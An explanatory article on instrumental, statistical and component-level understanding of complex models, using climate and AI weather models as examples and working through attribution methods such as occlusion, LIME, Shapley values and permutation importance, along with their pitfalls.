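# Component-level and statistical understanding of complex models

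## Three ways of understanding a model, and the question each one answers

A complex model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through so many interacting steps that no person can follow them all. Examples include climate models, which simulate the atmosphere and oceans over decades from the equations of physics; AI weather models, which forecast from patterns in past weather; and language models, which produce text. People who build or use these models want to know how accurate they are, whether they rely on sensible information, and which part is at fault when the output is wrong. Answering one of these questions seldom answers another.

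O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, matched each question with a kind of understanding. *Instrumental understanding* means knowing how well a model performs on a test, such as its error rate. *Statistical understanding* means being able to say which input-output relations a model follows and whether they make sense. *Component-level understanding* means being able to identify a component of the model as the cause of a success or failure. A component is a functional unit of the model's architecture, such as a neural network layer.

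They wrote for climate scientists who were taking up machine learning and might turn first to explainable AI (XAI), a family of methods for finding out which inputs mattered to a finished model's output. Of 178 records from three climate and weather journals, they counted 132 that used machine learning as a black box, though they caution that the count is not a systematic survey. They argue that XAI yields only statistical understanding. Climate modellers had for decades gone further with their own models by tracing errors to particular sub-models, and the paper urges them to seek the same kind of understanding of AI models.

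### What the models consist of

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, give the standard account. The input passes through a series of layers, and each layer consists of many nodes. In a simple network, a node takes the values of all the nodes in the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed non-linear function φ:

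*a* = φ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

The value *a* is the node's activation. If two incoming values are 3 and 2, with weights 0.5 and −0.25 and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 0.5. A common choice of φ turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged, so the activation is also 0.5. If the second incoming value rises to 6, the sum falls to −0.5 and the activation to zero. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with every input.

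An automated training procedure sets the network's weights. The network computes outputs for a batch of examples, a loss function measures how far those outputs are from the correct answers, and the procedure adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the developers test the network on new examples from the same distribution as the training data, so the score measures how well it performs under conditions like those in training. Neither training nor testing produces a record of what any given node is for.

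A component can be a single node or a larger unit. Each node does simple arithmetic, and Rabiza (2026) notes in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* that examining a node alone rarely shows what it contributes to the behaviour of the whole. Researchers therefore also look for larger units, such as circuits, which are small groups of nodes that carry out a task together. Designers choose a network's layers, but its circuits form during training and researchers have to find them.

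People wrote the parts of a climate model. The model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and steps the equations of physics forward in time across them. The coarse global models that Jebeile and colleagues describe have cells on the order of 100 km wide, which is far too coarse to resolve individual clouds. A grid of 2 km or less would capture the relevant storms, but running it over the whole globe for decades would take more computing power than anyone has. Modellers instead use a parameterization, a sub-model that estimates how a small-scale process such as cloud formation affects the whole cell, based on cell averages such as temperature and humidity.

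Because each parameterization has a known function, a modeller can suspect a specific one when the model produces an error. O'Loughlin and colleagues describe a 1995 study by Gleckler and others in which atmospheric models wrongly implied that the ocean carried heat northward in the Southern Hemisphere. When the team replaced the models' cloud radiation effects with observed ones, the implied heat flow turned poleward. But model parts and real processes do not match perfectly. The coupler, the code that joins sub-models, corresponds to nothing in nature, and no single parameterization represents cloud feedback, which is a real process.

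Some models combine the two sorts. Jebeile and colleagues discuss work by Gentine and others (2018), who replaced the 8,129 small cloud models embedded in a climate model's grid with neural networks. The hybrid ran ten times faster and agreed with the original surprisingly well, but the networks failed to conserve energy and moisture. A modeller could attribute that failure to the networks, which is component-level understanding of the climate model, without knowing what happens inside them. Which level of components an investigator has to understand depends on what they want to explain.

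### Seeing a model from outside and from inside

Black-box access means being able only to send inputs and read outputs. A customer who types questions into a commercial chatbot usually has this. Internal access means being able to read or change the weights or the intermediate values. Anyone who downloads a released model has it. For example, *Global Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Intensity Using Neural Weather Models* (2025) relied on FourCastNetv2-small, a weather model that its developers had released.

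People easily confuse access with understanding, partly because "black box" has a second, looser meaning. Researchers call a network a black box even when they have every weight, because a list of weights does not explain why the network produced a given output. Climate models are opaque in much the same way. O'Loughlin and colleagues point out that no one can know all the code of a modern climate model or follow its calculations as it steps through time.

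Research that uses internal access is also not always component-level. Higgs (2026) describes saliency analysis, a widely used XAI technique that works backwards through the network to compute how sensitive a chosen output is to each input. The computation needs the weights, but it provides statistical understanding because its result relates inputs to outputs without describing any part in between.

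### One weather model, three questions

Researchers have used all three approaches to study FourCastNet, an AI weather model that Jaideep Pathak and colleagues introduced in 2022, if we count work on its successor.

Instrumental understanding is knowing how well a model performs. According to the abstract of *FourCastNet* (2022), the model matched the accuracy of the Integrated Forecasting System, the physics-based model of the European weather centre ECMWF, at short lead times for large-scale variables. It did better on small-scale ones such as precipitation, and it produced a week's forecast in under two seconds. Knowing this may be enough for someone choosing a forecast for next Tuesday. Testing also revealed a fault. O'Loughlin and colleagues report that a numerical instability kept the model from forecasting as far as ten days ahead. From the scores, researchers could tell that the model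 broke down and roughly when, but not why.

The next question is what a forecast depends on. CW3E (2025), a weather research centre at the University of California San Diego, announced a study of this question, led by Jorge Baño-Medina, that used the second version of FourCastNet to examine the storm Xynthia. The team took a number that summarised the storm's forecast and computed how much it would change with a small change in each value of the starting conditions. They then mapped the results and compared the map with a similar one from a physics-based model. The input-output relation makes sense if an AI forecast of a storm depends on conditions where a meteorologist would expect the storm to draw its strength, but something is probably wrong if it depends on a patch of calm air on the other side of the world. The map does not identify a layer or a node as responsible in either case.

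To explain the instability, the developers had to examine the model's components. FourCastNet used the Fourier transform, which rewrites a map as a sum of waves. The transform treats the map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, so a traveller who leaves at the top comes back at the bottom. On Earth, a traveller who crosses the North Pole comes down the other side of the same hemisphere. The developers suspected that this mismatch caused the instability. Bonev, Kurth and colleagues (2023), in *Spherical Fourier Neural Operators*, replaced the transform with one built from waves that fit a sphere, and the new model ran stably for a simulated year, or 1,460 steps of six hours.

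This is good evidence, though the comparison is less clean than switching a part off inside a single network, because the old and new models were trained separately. But the developers had a mathematical reason to expect trouble from the old part before they replaced it, and the change had the effect they expected. The replacement has also stayed in use. *A library for differentiable signal processing and machine learning on the sphere* (2026) lists several weather and climate models built on it, and FourCastNet 3 combines it with layers that handle local detail.

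O'Loughlin and colleagues add that XAI would have been of limited value in finding the cause, since it examines only how inputs map to outputs. They seem right that it would have done little to identify the transform. But the developers did not try any XAI methods, so the case illustrates the claim but does not test it. A sensitivity map with odd patterns near the poles might at least have helped them work out where to look.

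### What counts as understanding

O'Loughlin and colleagues use "understanding" to mean "knowledge that could serve as a basis for an explanation about the model", which a second person can check. The feeling of understanding is a poor guide, since Jebeile and colleagues cite research showing that the sense of having grasped something inflates people's confidence in explanations. Understanding the climate through a model, rather than just understanding the model, also requires evidence that the model represents the climate well.

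O'Loughlin and colleagues judge whether a complex model is intelligible by adapting a test for theories that the philosopher of science Henk de Regt first set out with Dennis Dieks. A theory is intelligible to scientists, in a given context, if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who knows that the Fourier transform assumes a flat sheet can predict, before running anything, that errors should gather near the poles and that the same transform should do little harm on a domain that really is flat and periodic. Knowing only FourCastNet's error rate gives no grounds for either prediction.

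De Regt and Dieks stress in the abstract of *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (2003) that which theories pass the test depends on context and can change over time. It also depends on the person. A specialist in numerical methods would see the trouble at the poles sooner than a programmer new to weather models. The reviewer of de Regt's 2017 book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the test is only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails it might still be intelligible in some other way. The reviewer also worries that just-so stories could meet de Regt's standards for explaining a phenomenon. An account of a neural network can also be a just-so story, so a prediction made from it has to be checked against what the network does.

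Jebeile and colleagues point out that nobody can foresee some results in climate science without a computer, a difficulty that bears directly on large models. Modellers can anticipate a model's behaviour only after getting a feel for it by changing things in it, running it and looking at what happens. On this view, intelligibility comes in degrees and grows with the number of what-if questions a person can answer correctly. De Regt's own theory has no room for degrees, as Höhl notes in *Scientific Understanding*. O'Loughlin and colleagues need to add them because the climate modellers they use as an example understand some behaviours of their models well and others hardly at all.

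### Where the scheme stops, and where to begin

O'Loughlin and colleagues do not regard their three kinds of understanding as exhaustive. The parts of a climate model are separate in the code, but they interact so strongly that their combined effect is not the sum of their individual effects. The philosophers Johannes Lenhard and Eric Winsberg named this condition fuzzy modularity. For example, researchers have linked high equilibrium climate sensitivity (the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide) in recent models to the cloud parameterizations, but these interact with the rest of the model, and a full account would have to cover those interactions. The paper suggests that understanding how components interact may be another kind, and leaves it for others to develop.

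The value of each kind of understanding depends on what somebody needs to know. The paper calls the three kinds a hierarchy, which could suggest that component-level understanding is always best. But it clarifies in a footnote that a robust statistical relationship can be worth more than knowing how one component functions, especially since many important behaviours arise from several components at once.

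An investigator should decide which question to ask before choosing a method, because the question determines which test can answer it. A wind-farm operator choosing between two neural-network forecasts needs to compare the forecasts' past errors for wind at that site, and dissecting either network would not help. A forecaster who doubts tomorrow's storm warning needs to see which observations it depends on. A developer whose model breaks down after ten days needs to examine the model's parts. The questions tend to come up in that order, since people usually learn from a performance test that there is something to explain. Which questions a person can answer depends on their access to the model. Black-box access is enough for the operator, and also for the forecaster, who can change inputs and watch how the forecast responds. The developer needs internal access or the cooperation of someone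 who has it.

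## Testing a model by changing its inputs

Anyone who can run a model can do a perturbation test, which means changing one input and recording how the output changes. Many methods for explaining a finished model either run many such tests or calculate the effect of very small changes. They condense the results into attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares these scores to ordinary statistics such as a mean. Both reduce something too large to take in to a few numbers, and both mislead people who do not know what the numbers measure.

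A model small enough to check by hand shows how much the question matters. Suppose a toy model forecasts rain in millimetres from two inputs. The first, *x*₁, is 1 if the air is moist and 0 if it is dry. The second, *x*₂, is 1 if a weather front is present to lift the air and 0 if not. The model is

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = 10*x*₁ + 6*x*₁*x*₂

Moist air alone brings 10 mm of rain, moist air with a front brings 16 mm, and a front in dry air brings none. Today the air is moist and there is a front, so the forecast is 16 mm.

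### Removing or shuffling one input

Occlusion replaces one input with a baseline, a value that represents the input's absence, and measures how far the output falls. With an image, an investigator might slide a grey patch across the picture and note where it changes the model's answer most. In the toy model, let the baseline be dry air and no front, (0, 0). Removing only the moist air lowers the forecast from 16 mm to 0, and removing only the front lowers it to 10 mm. These drops of 16 mm and 6 mm add up to 22 mm, more than the whole forecast, because the extra 6 mm needs both inputs and disappears whichever one is missing.

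Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on an input across a whole set of cases. The investigator shuffles one input's values among the cases and records how much the model's error rises. Suppose a large test set contains the four combinations of air and front equally often, and the toy model forecasts all of them correctly. Shuffling the moisture values changes them in about half the cases, and each changed forecast is wrong by 10 or 16 mm, so the mean error rises from zero to 6.5 mm. Shuffling the front values instead raises it to 1.5 mm. An input can strongly affect a model's outputs and still have an importance close to zero if using it doesn't make the outputs more accurate.

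### Fitting a straight line near one case

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) describes how a complex model behaves near a single input. It generates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each, and gives more weight to those most similar to the original. It then fits a linear model to the weighted results and reports the coefficients as the attributions.

A LIME score depends on how its user defines "near". If the altered copies of today's weather vary both inputs slightly and independently around (1, 1), the coefficients come out close to 16 and 6. LIME can also switch parts of the input off, as in O'Loughlin and colleagues' example of changing clusters of pixels in an image. In the toy model, this allows only four possible copies. Weighting all four equally gives coefficients of 13 and 3, but giving almost no weight to the copy with both inputs off returns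 the coefficients to 16 and 6.

### Sharing the output among the inputs

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a joint gain among the members of a coalition. Here the members are the inputs, and the gain is the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. The share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*) ]

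The sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*, including the empty group. There are *d* inputs in total and |*S*| in the group. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others are at the baseline, so the second bracket is the change in output from adding input *i* to the group. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders of the inputs in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The sum is therefore the average change from adding input *i*, taken over all possible orders.

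Two inputs can be added in two orders. If the moist air comes first, it raises the forecast from 0 to 10 mm and the front then adds 6 mm. If the front comes first, it adds nothing and the moist air then adds 16 mm. Averaged over the two orders, the moist air contributes 13 mm and the front 3 mm. These shares add up to 16 mm, the whole difference from the baseline, as Shapley values always do.

A forecaster in a humid region might prefer a baseline of (1, 0), moist air without a front, because most days there are like that. The baseline forecast is 10 mm. Moist air gets a share of 0 because it is present both today and in the baseline, and the front gets 6. The model is the same as before, but the forecaster is now explaining why it should rain 16 mm instead of the usual 10 mm, rather than instead of staying dry.

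SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is a family of methods that applies these values to machine learning. In the version that Bordt and colleagues describe, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over a range of data, given the actual values of the inputs in *S*. If the four kinds of day are equally common, the average forecast is 6.5 mm. Today's forecast exceeds that average by 9.5 mm, of which moist air accounts for 7.25 mm and the front for 2.25 mm. An exact calculation needs a value for every group of inputs, and the number of groups grows from four with two inputs to over a million with twenty. For models with many inputs, the software therefore usually estimates the shares from a sample of groups.

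### Making the change very small

A perturbation test can change one input by a small amount *h* and divide the change in output by *h*. The gradient for that input is the limit of this ratio as *h* approaches zero. If the toy model's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, the gradient is 10 + 6*x*₂ for moist air and 6*x*₁ for the front. Today these are 16 and 6. On a dry day with no front, they would be 10 and 0.

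Today's gradients equal the drops from occlusion only because the toy forecast rises in a straight line when either input changes alone. Many models level off. If a model's rain forecast stops rising once humidity passes 80%, its gradient for humidity is zero at 95%, even though removing the moisture would remove the rain. Integrated gradients deal with this by averaging each input's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the actual case, then multiplying the average by the change in that input. For today's forecast with baseline (0, 0), they give 13 and 3, the same as the Shapley values, though the two methods can differ for other functions.

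Saliency analysis computes an output's gradients with respect to all the inputs, even millions of them, in one backward pass through the network. Someone with only black-box access can approximate these gradients by changing each input slightly in turn, which takes at least one extra run per input.

Every score for the toy forecast is correct, and each answers a different question.

| Question | Method | Moist air | Front |
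|---|---|---|---|
| How far would today's forecast fall without this input? | Occlusion, baseline (0, 0) | 16 | 6 |
| What is its share of the 16 mm above a dry day with no front? | Shapley values, baseline (0, 0) | 13 | 3 |
| What is its share of the 6 mm above a moist day with no front? | Shapley values, baseline (1, 0) | 0 | 6 |
| What is its share of the 9.5 mm above the average forecast? | SHAP | 7.25 | 2.25 |
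| How fast does today's forecast change with a slight change in it? | Gradient | 16 | 6 |
| How much larger is the average error over many days without its information? | Permutation importance | 6.5 | 1.5 |

Bordt and colleagues argue that attribution methods lack a clear interpretation. The methods are all meant to identify the important inputs, but they give different answers for the same model, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. The toy model supports their argument insofar as "important" has no single meaning, even for a function of two inputs. But each row of the table has a definite meaning, so the scores are usable as long as whoever reports them also states which question they answer.

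### Three networks with similar test scores

Attributions provide statistical understanding only if someone can say what the model should depend on. This is fairly easy for local temperature near the ground, which depends mainly on the air around and above it. *Using Explainability to Inform Statistical Downscaling Based on Deep Learning* (González-Abad, Baño-Medina and Gutiérrez, 2023) used this expectation to distinguish between three neural networks that standard tests could not separate.

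The networks performed downscaling, which means estimating local conditions from coarse ones. From daily maps of temperature, humidity, wind and pressure-surface height on a 2° grid, they estimated the temperature near the ground across North America on a 0.5° grid. All three did reasonably well on data held back from training. CNN-UNET had the lowest typical error, but no network was best on every score in every region, and the team saw no reason to discard any.

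The team then gave the networks maps from a climate model's simulation of strong warming up to 2100. Downscaling should add local detail without changing the overall warming of a large region, so each network's regional warming should have stayed close to the climate model's. CNN-UNET's did, but the warming from the other two networks, CNN-DeepESD and CNN-PAN, differed from the climate model's in the central and southern regions, by more than 2 °C in some cases. The differences were largest in the warm season.

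To find out why, the researchers computed integrated gradients for every output location on every day of the test period. They ignored the signs, scaled each map by its largest value and dropped the weakest scores to reduce noise. They then added up the maps for all output locations to see which inputs mattered most overall. To measure how widely the influential inputs were scattered, they weighted each score by the input's distance from the output location and added up the results.

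CNN-UNET and CNN-DeepESD depended mostly on air temperature at the lowest level, as a meteorologist would expect. This was also the leading input for CNN-PAN. The scatter was close to zero across the continent for CNN-UNET, higher for CNN-DeepESD, particularly in the south in August, and highest and most widespread for CNN-PAN. For one southern location that the team examined closely, the maps for CNN-DeepESD and CNN-PAN showed noisy scores over the whole area.

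The maps, which use only present-day data, give a reason to trust one network over the others in a warmer climate. But the paper presents the implausible projections first and then uses the maps to explain them, so it does not show that anyone would have rejected the two networks from the maps alone. The projections also look implausible only when compared with the climate model, which is used in place of observations of the future climate.

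González-Abad and colleagues also explain why testing did not reveal the faults. Temperatures in the south vary little, so even a poor rule produces only small errors there, and training did little to correct it. They attribute the faults to the final dense layers of the two networks, which connect every part of the map to every output, whereas CNN-UNET has only layers that combine neighbouring points. This is plausible, but the networks also differ in other ways, and the maps alone show only that distant inputs matter. O'Loughlin and colleagues use the study as their detailed example of statistical understanding.

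### Tests with a known answer

For some changes, physics predicts both which inputs should matter and the whole response. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (Hakim and Masanam, 2023) applies four such changes to Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model that Kaifeng Bi and colleagues published in 2023. The paper tests whether the model encoded atmospheric dynamics or only patterns that keep forecast errors small.

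They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere instead of a real day, so that no other weather would hide the effect of a disturbance. Left alone, the model would have changed this average state at the first step. The researchers therefore measured that change once and subtracted it from every step:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *N*(*x*(*t*)) − [*N*(*x̄*) − *x̄*] + *f*

Here *N* is the model, *x* is the state of the atmosphere, *x̄* is the average state and *f* is a steady push, which is zero in three of the four experiments. If *x* starts at *x̄* and there is no push, it stays there, so anything that develops must come from the disturbance.

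One experiment tested how wind responds to low pressure. On a rotating planet, air starts to flow towards a low, but the rotation deflects it until it blows around the low. Hakim and Masanam added a low about 5 km above the North Pacific and left the wind and everything else unchanged. The low was 100 m deep, measured as the dip in a surface of constant pressure. After one hour, air in the model was moving towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, the wind had reached about 10 metres per second and turned clockwise. After six, it blew nearly parallel to the contours of the low, which had weakened to 58 m. The timing is reasonable, since the plane of a freely swinging pendulum at that latitude takes about nine hours to make a quarter turn. This is the test that the model was least likely to pass by imitating past weather, because outside the tropics wind and pressure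 are rarely so far out of balance.

The other experiments tested larger weather patterns. Heating the tropical atmosphere steadily by 0.1 °C a day produced the wind pattern that theory predicts near the heating and sent waves into the middle latitudes of both hemispheres. A disturbance in the winter jet stream grew into storms with realistic fronts. Lows in the tropical Atlantic had to begin about 5 hPa deep to intensify, and stronger ones quickly became hurricanes. A low that had previously intensified died out when all the water vapour was removed, as it should, because condensing vapour supplies a hurricane's energy.

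Hakim and Masanam had expected the model to let a local disturbance affect the whole globe at once, since nothing in its training prevented this. Instead, the disturbance spread outwards in a physically realistic way in every experiment, and they concluded that the model encodes realistic physics. They describe the agreement with theory as qualitative, "if not quantitative", and they did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model. Passing these tests therefore shows that the model responds to this kind of disturbance in the way theory predicts, but not how accurately it does so or how it would respond to other kinds.

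*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) extends the approach by directly comparing FuXi, an AI weather model, with WRF, a physics-based one. The researchers searched for changes to the starting conditions that would grow quickly in FuXi, then put the same changes into WRF and compared their structure and growth in the two models.

*Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) applies these tests to the ocean, with more extreme changes to the inputs. In one experiment, the team placed patches of long swell in an otherwise calm ocean, a situation absent from the training data. In the forecast, the swell crossed the ocean basins coherently and the wind raised new waves, as it should. But the Antarctic sea ice edge implied by the wave heights was too far north. That version of the model had no ice variables, and the artificial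 starting state lacked the traces of ice that real wave fields contain.

In the other experiment, the team deleted all the sea ice from a version of the model that included it and ran the model for two months. The ice returned gradually, first in the Arctic after a February start and first in the Antarctic after an August start, which matches the seasons in which each freezes. It would have returned at once if the model had been filling in ice wherever its other inputs indicated there had been some. The area of the ice also recovered faster than its volume, since ice takes time to thicken.

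### When the model fails, or the answer is uncertain

In repeated tests, AI weather models have failed to reproduce the butterfly effect in its strict sense. The effect appears in physics-based models, where tiny errors at small scales grow extremely fast and spread to larger ones, so making the starting conditions more accurate brings less and less benefit. Tobias Selz and George Craig reported in 2023 that an AI model did not reproduce it. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) came to a similar conclusion about four recent models, in which errors did spread to larger scales but very small ones did not grow fast enough at the start.

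In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause. Pangu-Weather consists of four separately trained networks, which step the forecast forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours respectively. In the 24-hour network, small disturbances grew slowly and at the same rate whatever their size. In the 1-hour network, they grew fast and at a rate that depended on their size, much as in a physics-based model. But the 1-hour network's forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days, compared with 9.3 days for the 24-hour network.

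The team suspected that the training data were responsible, because the data leave out the small, fast motions through which errors grow. To test this, they trained twelve networks of the same design on a simple chaotic system with slow and fast variables. The networks trained on complete data showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, and their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals. Shortening the interval without adding the fast variables did not restore the rapid error growth, which is evidence against the idea that short time steps alone produce it.

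A network can therefore both fail this test and forecast better because it has learned the average effect of small motions on large ones without the rapid growth of errors in the small motions. Hassanzadeh and colleagues add that the expected answer depends heavily on physics-based simulations, which have their own flaws, so disagreement with them does not prove an AI model wrong. The failure is probably acceptable to someone who wants a single forecast for next week, but it matters more to someone who runs many slightly different forecasts and uses their spread to judge how uncertain the weather is.

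Scientists may also be wrong about what answer to expect. *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) gave four AI models perfect values for one variable, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the models' other variables improved. In two of the models, the correction spread sensibly even in the tropics, where scientists had assumed for decades that it would mostly fail. The paper takes this as support for a 1969 prediction. A test that marked the models against the more recent assumption would have counted the same result as a failure.

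For some input changes, nobody knows for certain what the model should predict. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models that simulate the atmosphere over decades from given sea surface temperatures. One test raised those temperatures everywhere by 2 °C and then by 4 °C, well outside the training distribution, and the models' predictions diverged. Physics-based models indicate which responses are plausible, but the divergence alone shows only that some of the AI models are wrong.

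Raising only the sea temperature in that test may also introduce some of the effects of higher carbon dioxide. Henn and colleagues excluded carbon dioxide from the inputs because it rises so steadily that a model can infer the date from it and memorise when past events happened. But warmer seas and higher carbon dioxide went together in the training data, so a model may have learned to attribute the effects of both to sea temperature.

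### Choosing what to change

A practitioner first has to choose a baseline, which should match the comparison they care about. For a weather model, the baseline can be a whole state of the atmosphere. When Hakim and Masanam repeated their storm experiment with the average summer atmosphere instead of the winter one, the storms were much weaker and the small, intense polar lows did not appear. Both results are correct, but someone who saw only the summer run might have concluded that the model could not produce polar lows.

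The size of the change can also determine the result. An investigator who tried only a 3 hPa low in the tropical Atlantic would have concluded that Pangu-Weather does not develop hurricanes. In the butterfly tests, AI and physics-based models behaved alike for large disturbances and differed only for tiny ones, so testing only large disturbances would have missed the difference. It is safest to try several sizes, starting with one that matters in practice, such as the typical error of a measuring instrument. Very small changes can be lost to rounding, and very large ones can produce inputs unlike the model's training data.

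The choice between changing one input and changing a group depends on whether the question is about the world or about the model. To simulate a world without sea ice, the ECMWF team set every ice variable to zero and warmed the water where the ice had been, because the model could have inferred from cold water that ice belonged there. Hakim and Masanam changed only the pressure field in their wind experiment, because they were testing how the model connects pressure with wind. Grouping also matters when inputs carry nearly the same information, as neighbouring points on a weather map do. Removing one point may have no effect even if the model depends heavily on the region.

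Finally, a practitioner can examine one case or many. A forecaster who doubts tomorrow's storm warning needs scores for tomorrow's forecast. To learn how their networks behaved in general, González-Abad and colleagues combined scores from many days, ignoring signs so that positive and negative contributions wouldn't cancel out. But an average can hide the conditions under which an input matters. In the toy model, removing a front reduces rainfall by 6 mm when the air is moist and has no effect when it is dry. If both kinds of air are equally common, the average reduction is 3 mm, which doesn't match either kind of day.

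## Checking whether an input-based explanation can be trusted

A correctly calculated attribution can still mislead. The method may have run the model on inputs that never occur in practice, a second method may rank the input features differently, or the score may be irrelevant to the user's question. It makes sense to check first whether the inputs are realistic, because there is little point in comparing scores from cases that never occur.

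### Inputs that never occur

Suppose a model takes readings from two thermometers that stand side by side, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the readings match throughout the data. Here are two models it could be:

*f* = *x*₁

*g* = *x*₁ + 100(*x*₁ − *x*₂)²

The extra term in *g* is zero whenever the readings match, so the two models agree on every case in the data and no accuracy test on that data can distinguish them. But at (1, 0), *f* gives 1 and *g* gives 101.

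Several of the methods in the previous section run the model at points like (1, 0). If half the cases in the data are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), and both models forecast them perfectly, shuffling *x*₂ leaves the error of *f* at zero but raises the average error of *g* to 50. The second thermometer therefore looks irrelevant in *f* and very important in *g*. But the Shapley values for the case (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) are the same in both models, 1 for *x*₁ and 0 for *x*₂, because the absurd outputs of *g* at (1, 0) and (0, 1) cancel out. Scores can therefore look reasonable even when they are computed from unrealistic inputs.

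The shuffling result for *g* is right in one sense, because if the second thermometer broke, the forecasts of *g* would go badly wrong and those of *f* would not. But it is the wrong result for someone who wants to know how *g* makes its forecasts while both thermometers work.

*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) showed that ordinary models have the same problem when inputs rise and fall together. The researchers simulated an outcome that was a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, so they knew how the inputs should rank. The first five had a weight of 1 and the ninth a weight of 1.2. When all the inputs were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for linear models, neural networks and random forests (which average the predictions of many decision trees). When the first two inputs had a correlation of 0.9, it still ranked the inputs correctly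 for the linear models, but for the forests and networks it ranked those two above the three others with the same weight, and often above the ninth.

Shuffling an input to measure its importance can mislead when that input is correlated with another. Hooker and Mentch attribute this to extrapolation. Shuffling can pair a high value of one input with a low value of the other, a combination the model has rarely or never seen. A decision tree has no similar cases to average there, so it uses cases from one end of the data or the other. Neural networks trained on the same kind of data differed widely from one another in these empty regions. With both kinds of model, the output can change a lot, and the method counts that change as importance. In their plainest example, a dataset records both sex and pregnancy, and shuffling the pregnancy column creates records of pregnant men.

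SHAP values can be absurdly large. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to a well-known dataset of Boston house prices. One house had a market value of 8.8 thousand dollars and the model predicted 6.0, but the SHAP value of the local property tax rate was 448. SHAP calculated this value by running the model on artificial houses, one of which had a predicted price of about −1,000. SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so large negative values must have offset the 448. The values for highway access went as low as about −400.

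A practitioner can easily check for extrapolation by plotting the altered inputs together with the real data to see whether they fall in empty regions. They can also compare the model's predictions on the altered inputs with its predictions on real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues did. A long tail of impossible prices in the predictions on altered inputs means the scores reflect extrapolation. The same check on a random forest trained on the Boston data found little wrong, probably because a forest averages prices from its training data and cannot predict far outside their range.

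The two main remedies are conditional permutation and retraining. In conditional permutation, a practitioner draws new values for an input that fit the values of the other inputs. In retraining, the practitioner removes or shuffles the input, trains the model again and measures how much accuracy falls. Both take more work than plain shuffling. Conditional permutation requires a second model of how each input depends on the others, and that model can be wrong. Retraining requires a new training run for every input, and it measures how much the input helps training produce an accurate model rather than how the existing model uses it.

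Borgonovo and colleagues offer a version of conditional permutation. They convert each input to a score on a bell curve, predict that score from the scores of the other inputs, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the results back. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the inputs depend on one another in a particular way, called a Gaussian copula. In the Boston regression, this method reduced the importance of the share of land zoned for large plots from about 220 to 0.72. A second restricted method in the same paper reduced it only to 54.

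A conditional score measures only what an input adds to the others. Once *x*₂ is known, *x*₁ can take only one value, so conditional permutation changes nothing and both thermometers score zero, even though *f* depends entirely on the first. Hooker and Mentch advise removing correlated inputs in pairs and retraining, since no single-input score measures what the pair contributes together.

An unrealistic input can be useful when the right output is known. Hakim and Masanam deliberately put a low-pressure system into a weather model without the matching wind, because they knew from physics how the wind should respond. Unrealistic inputs become a problem when nobody knows what the right output would be and a method averages the model's output into a score anyway. Someone could also exploit the difference between artificial and real inputs by building a model that appears harmless on the artificial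 ones and behaves differently on the real ones.

### When two methods disagree

Two explanation methods can disagree even when the inputs are realistic. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They counted methods as disagreeing when they picked different top inputs, ranked them differently or gave them opposite signs. Nearly all of them knew that a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value are on different scales, so they did not count a difference in the numbers alone.

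Krishna and colleagues defined measures based on these complaints. Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* inputs that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that both explanations also put in the same position. If one method lists humidity, pressure and wind as its top three and another lists pressure, humidity and temperature, their feature agreement is two thirds and their rank agreement is zero.

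They then compared six methods on four datasets and eight models. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. For an image classifier, LIME and a version of SHAP ranked segments of the picture similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. But the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, was 0.001 when they scored single pixels. The researchers used large samples and checked that the scores had settled, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this. However, some of the disagreement arises only because the methods are designed to calculate different things, and the agreement measures cannot distinguish this from an error.

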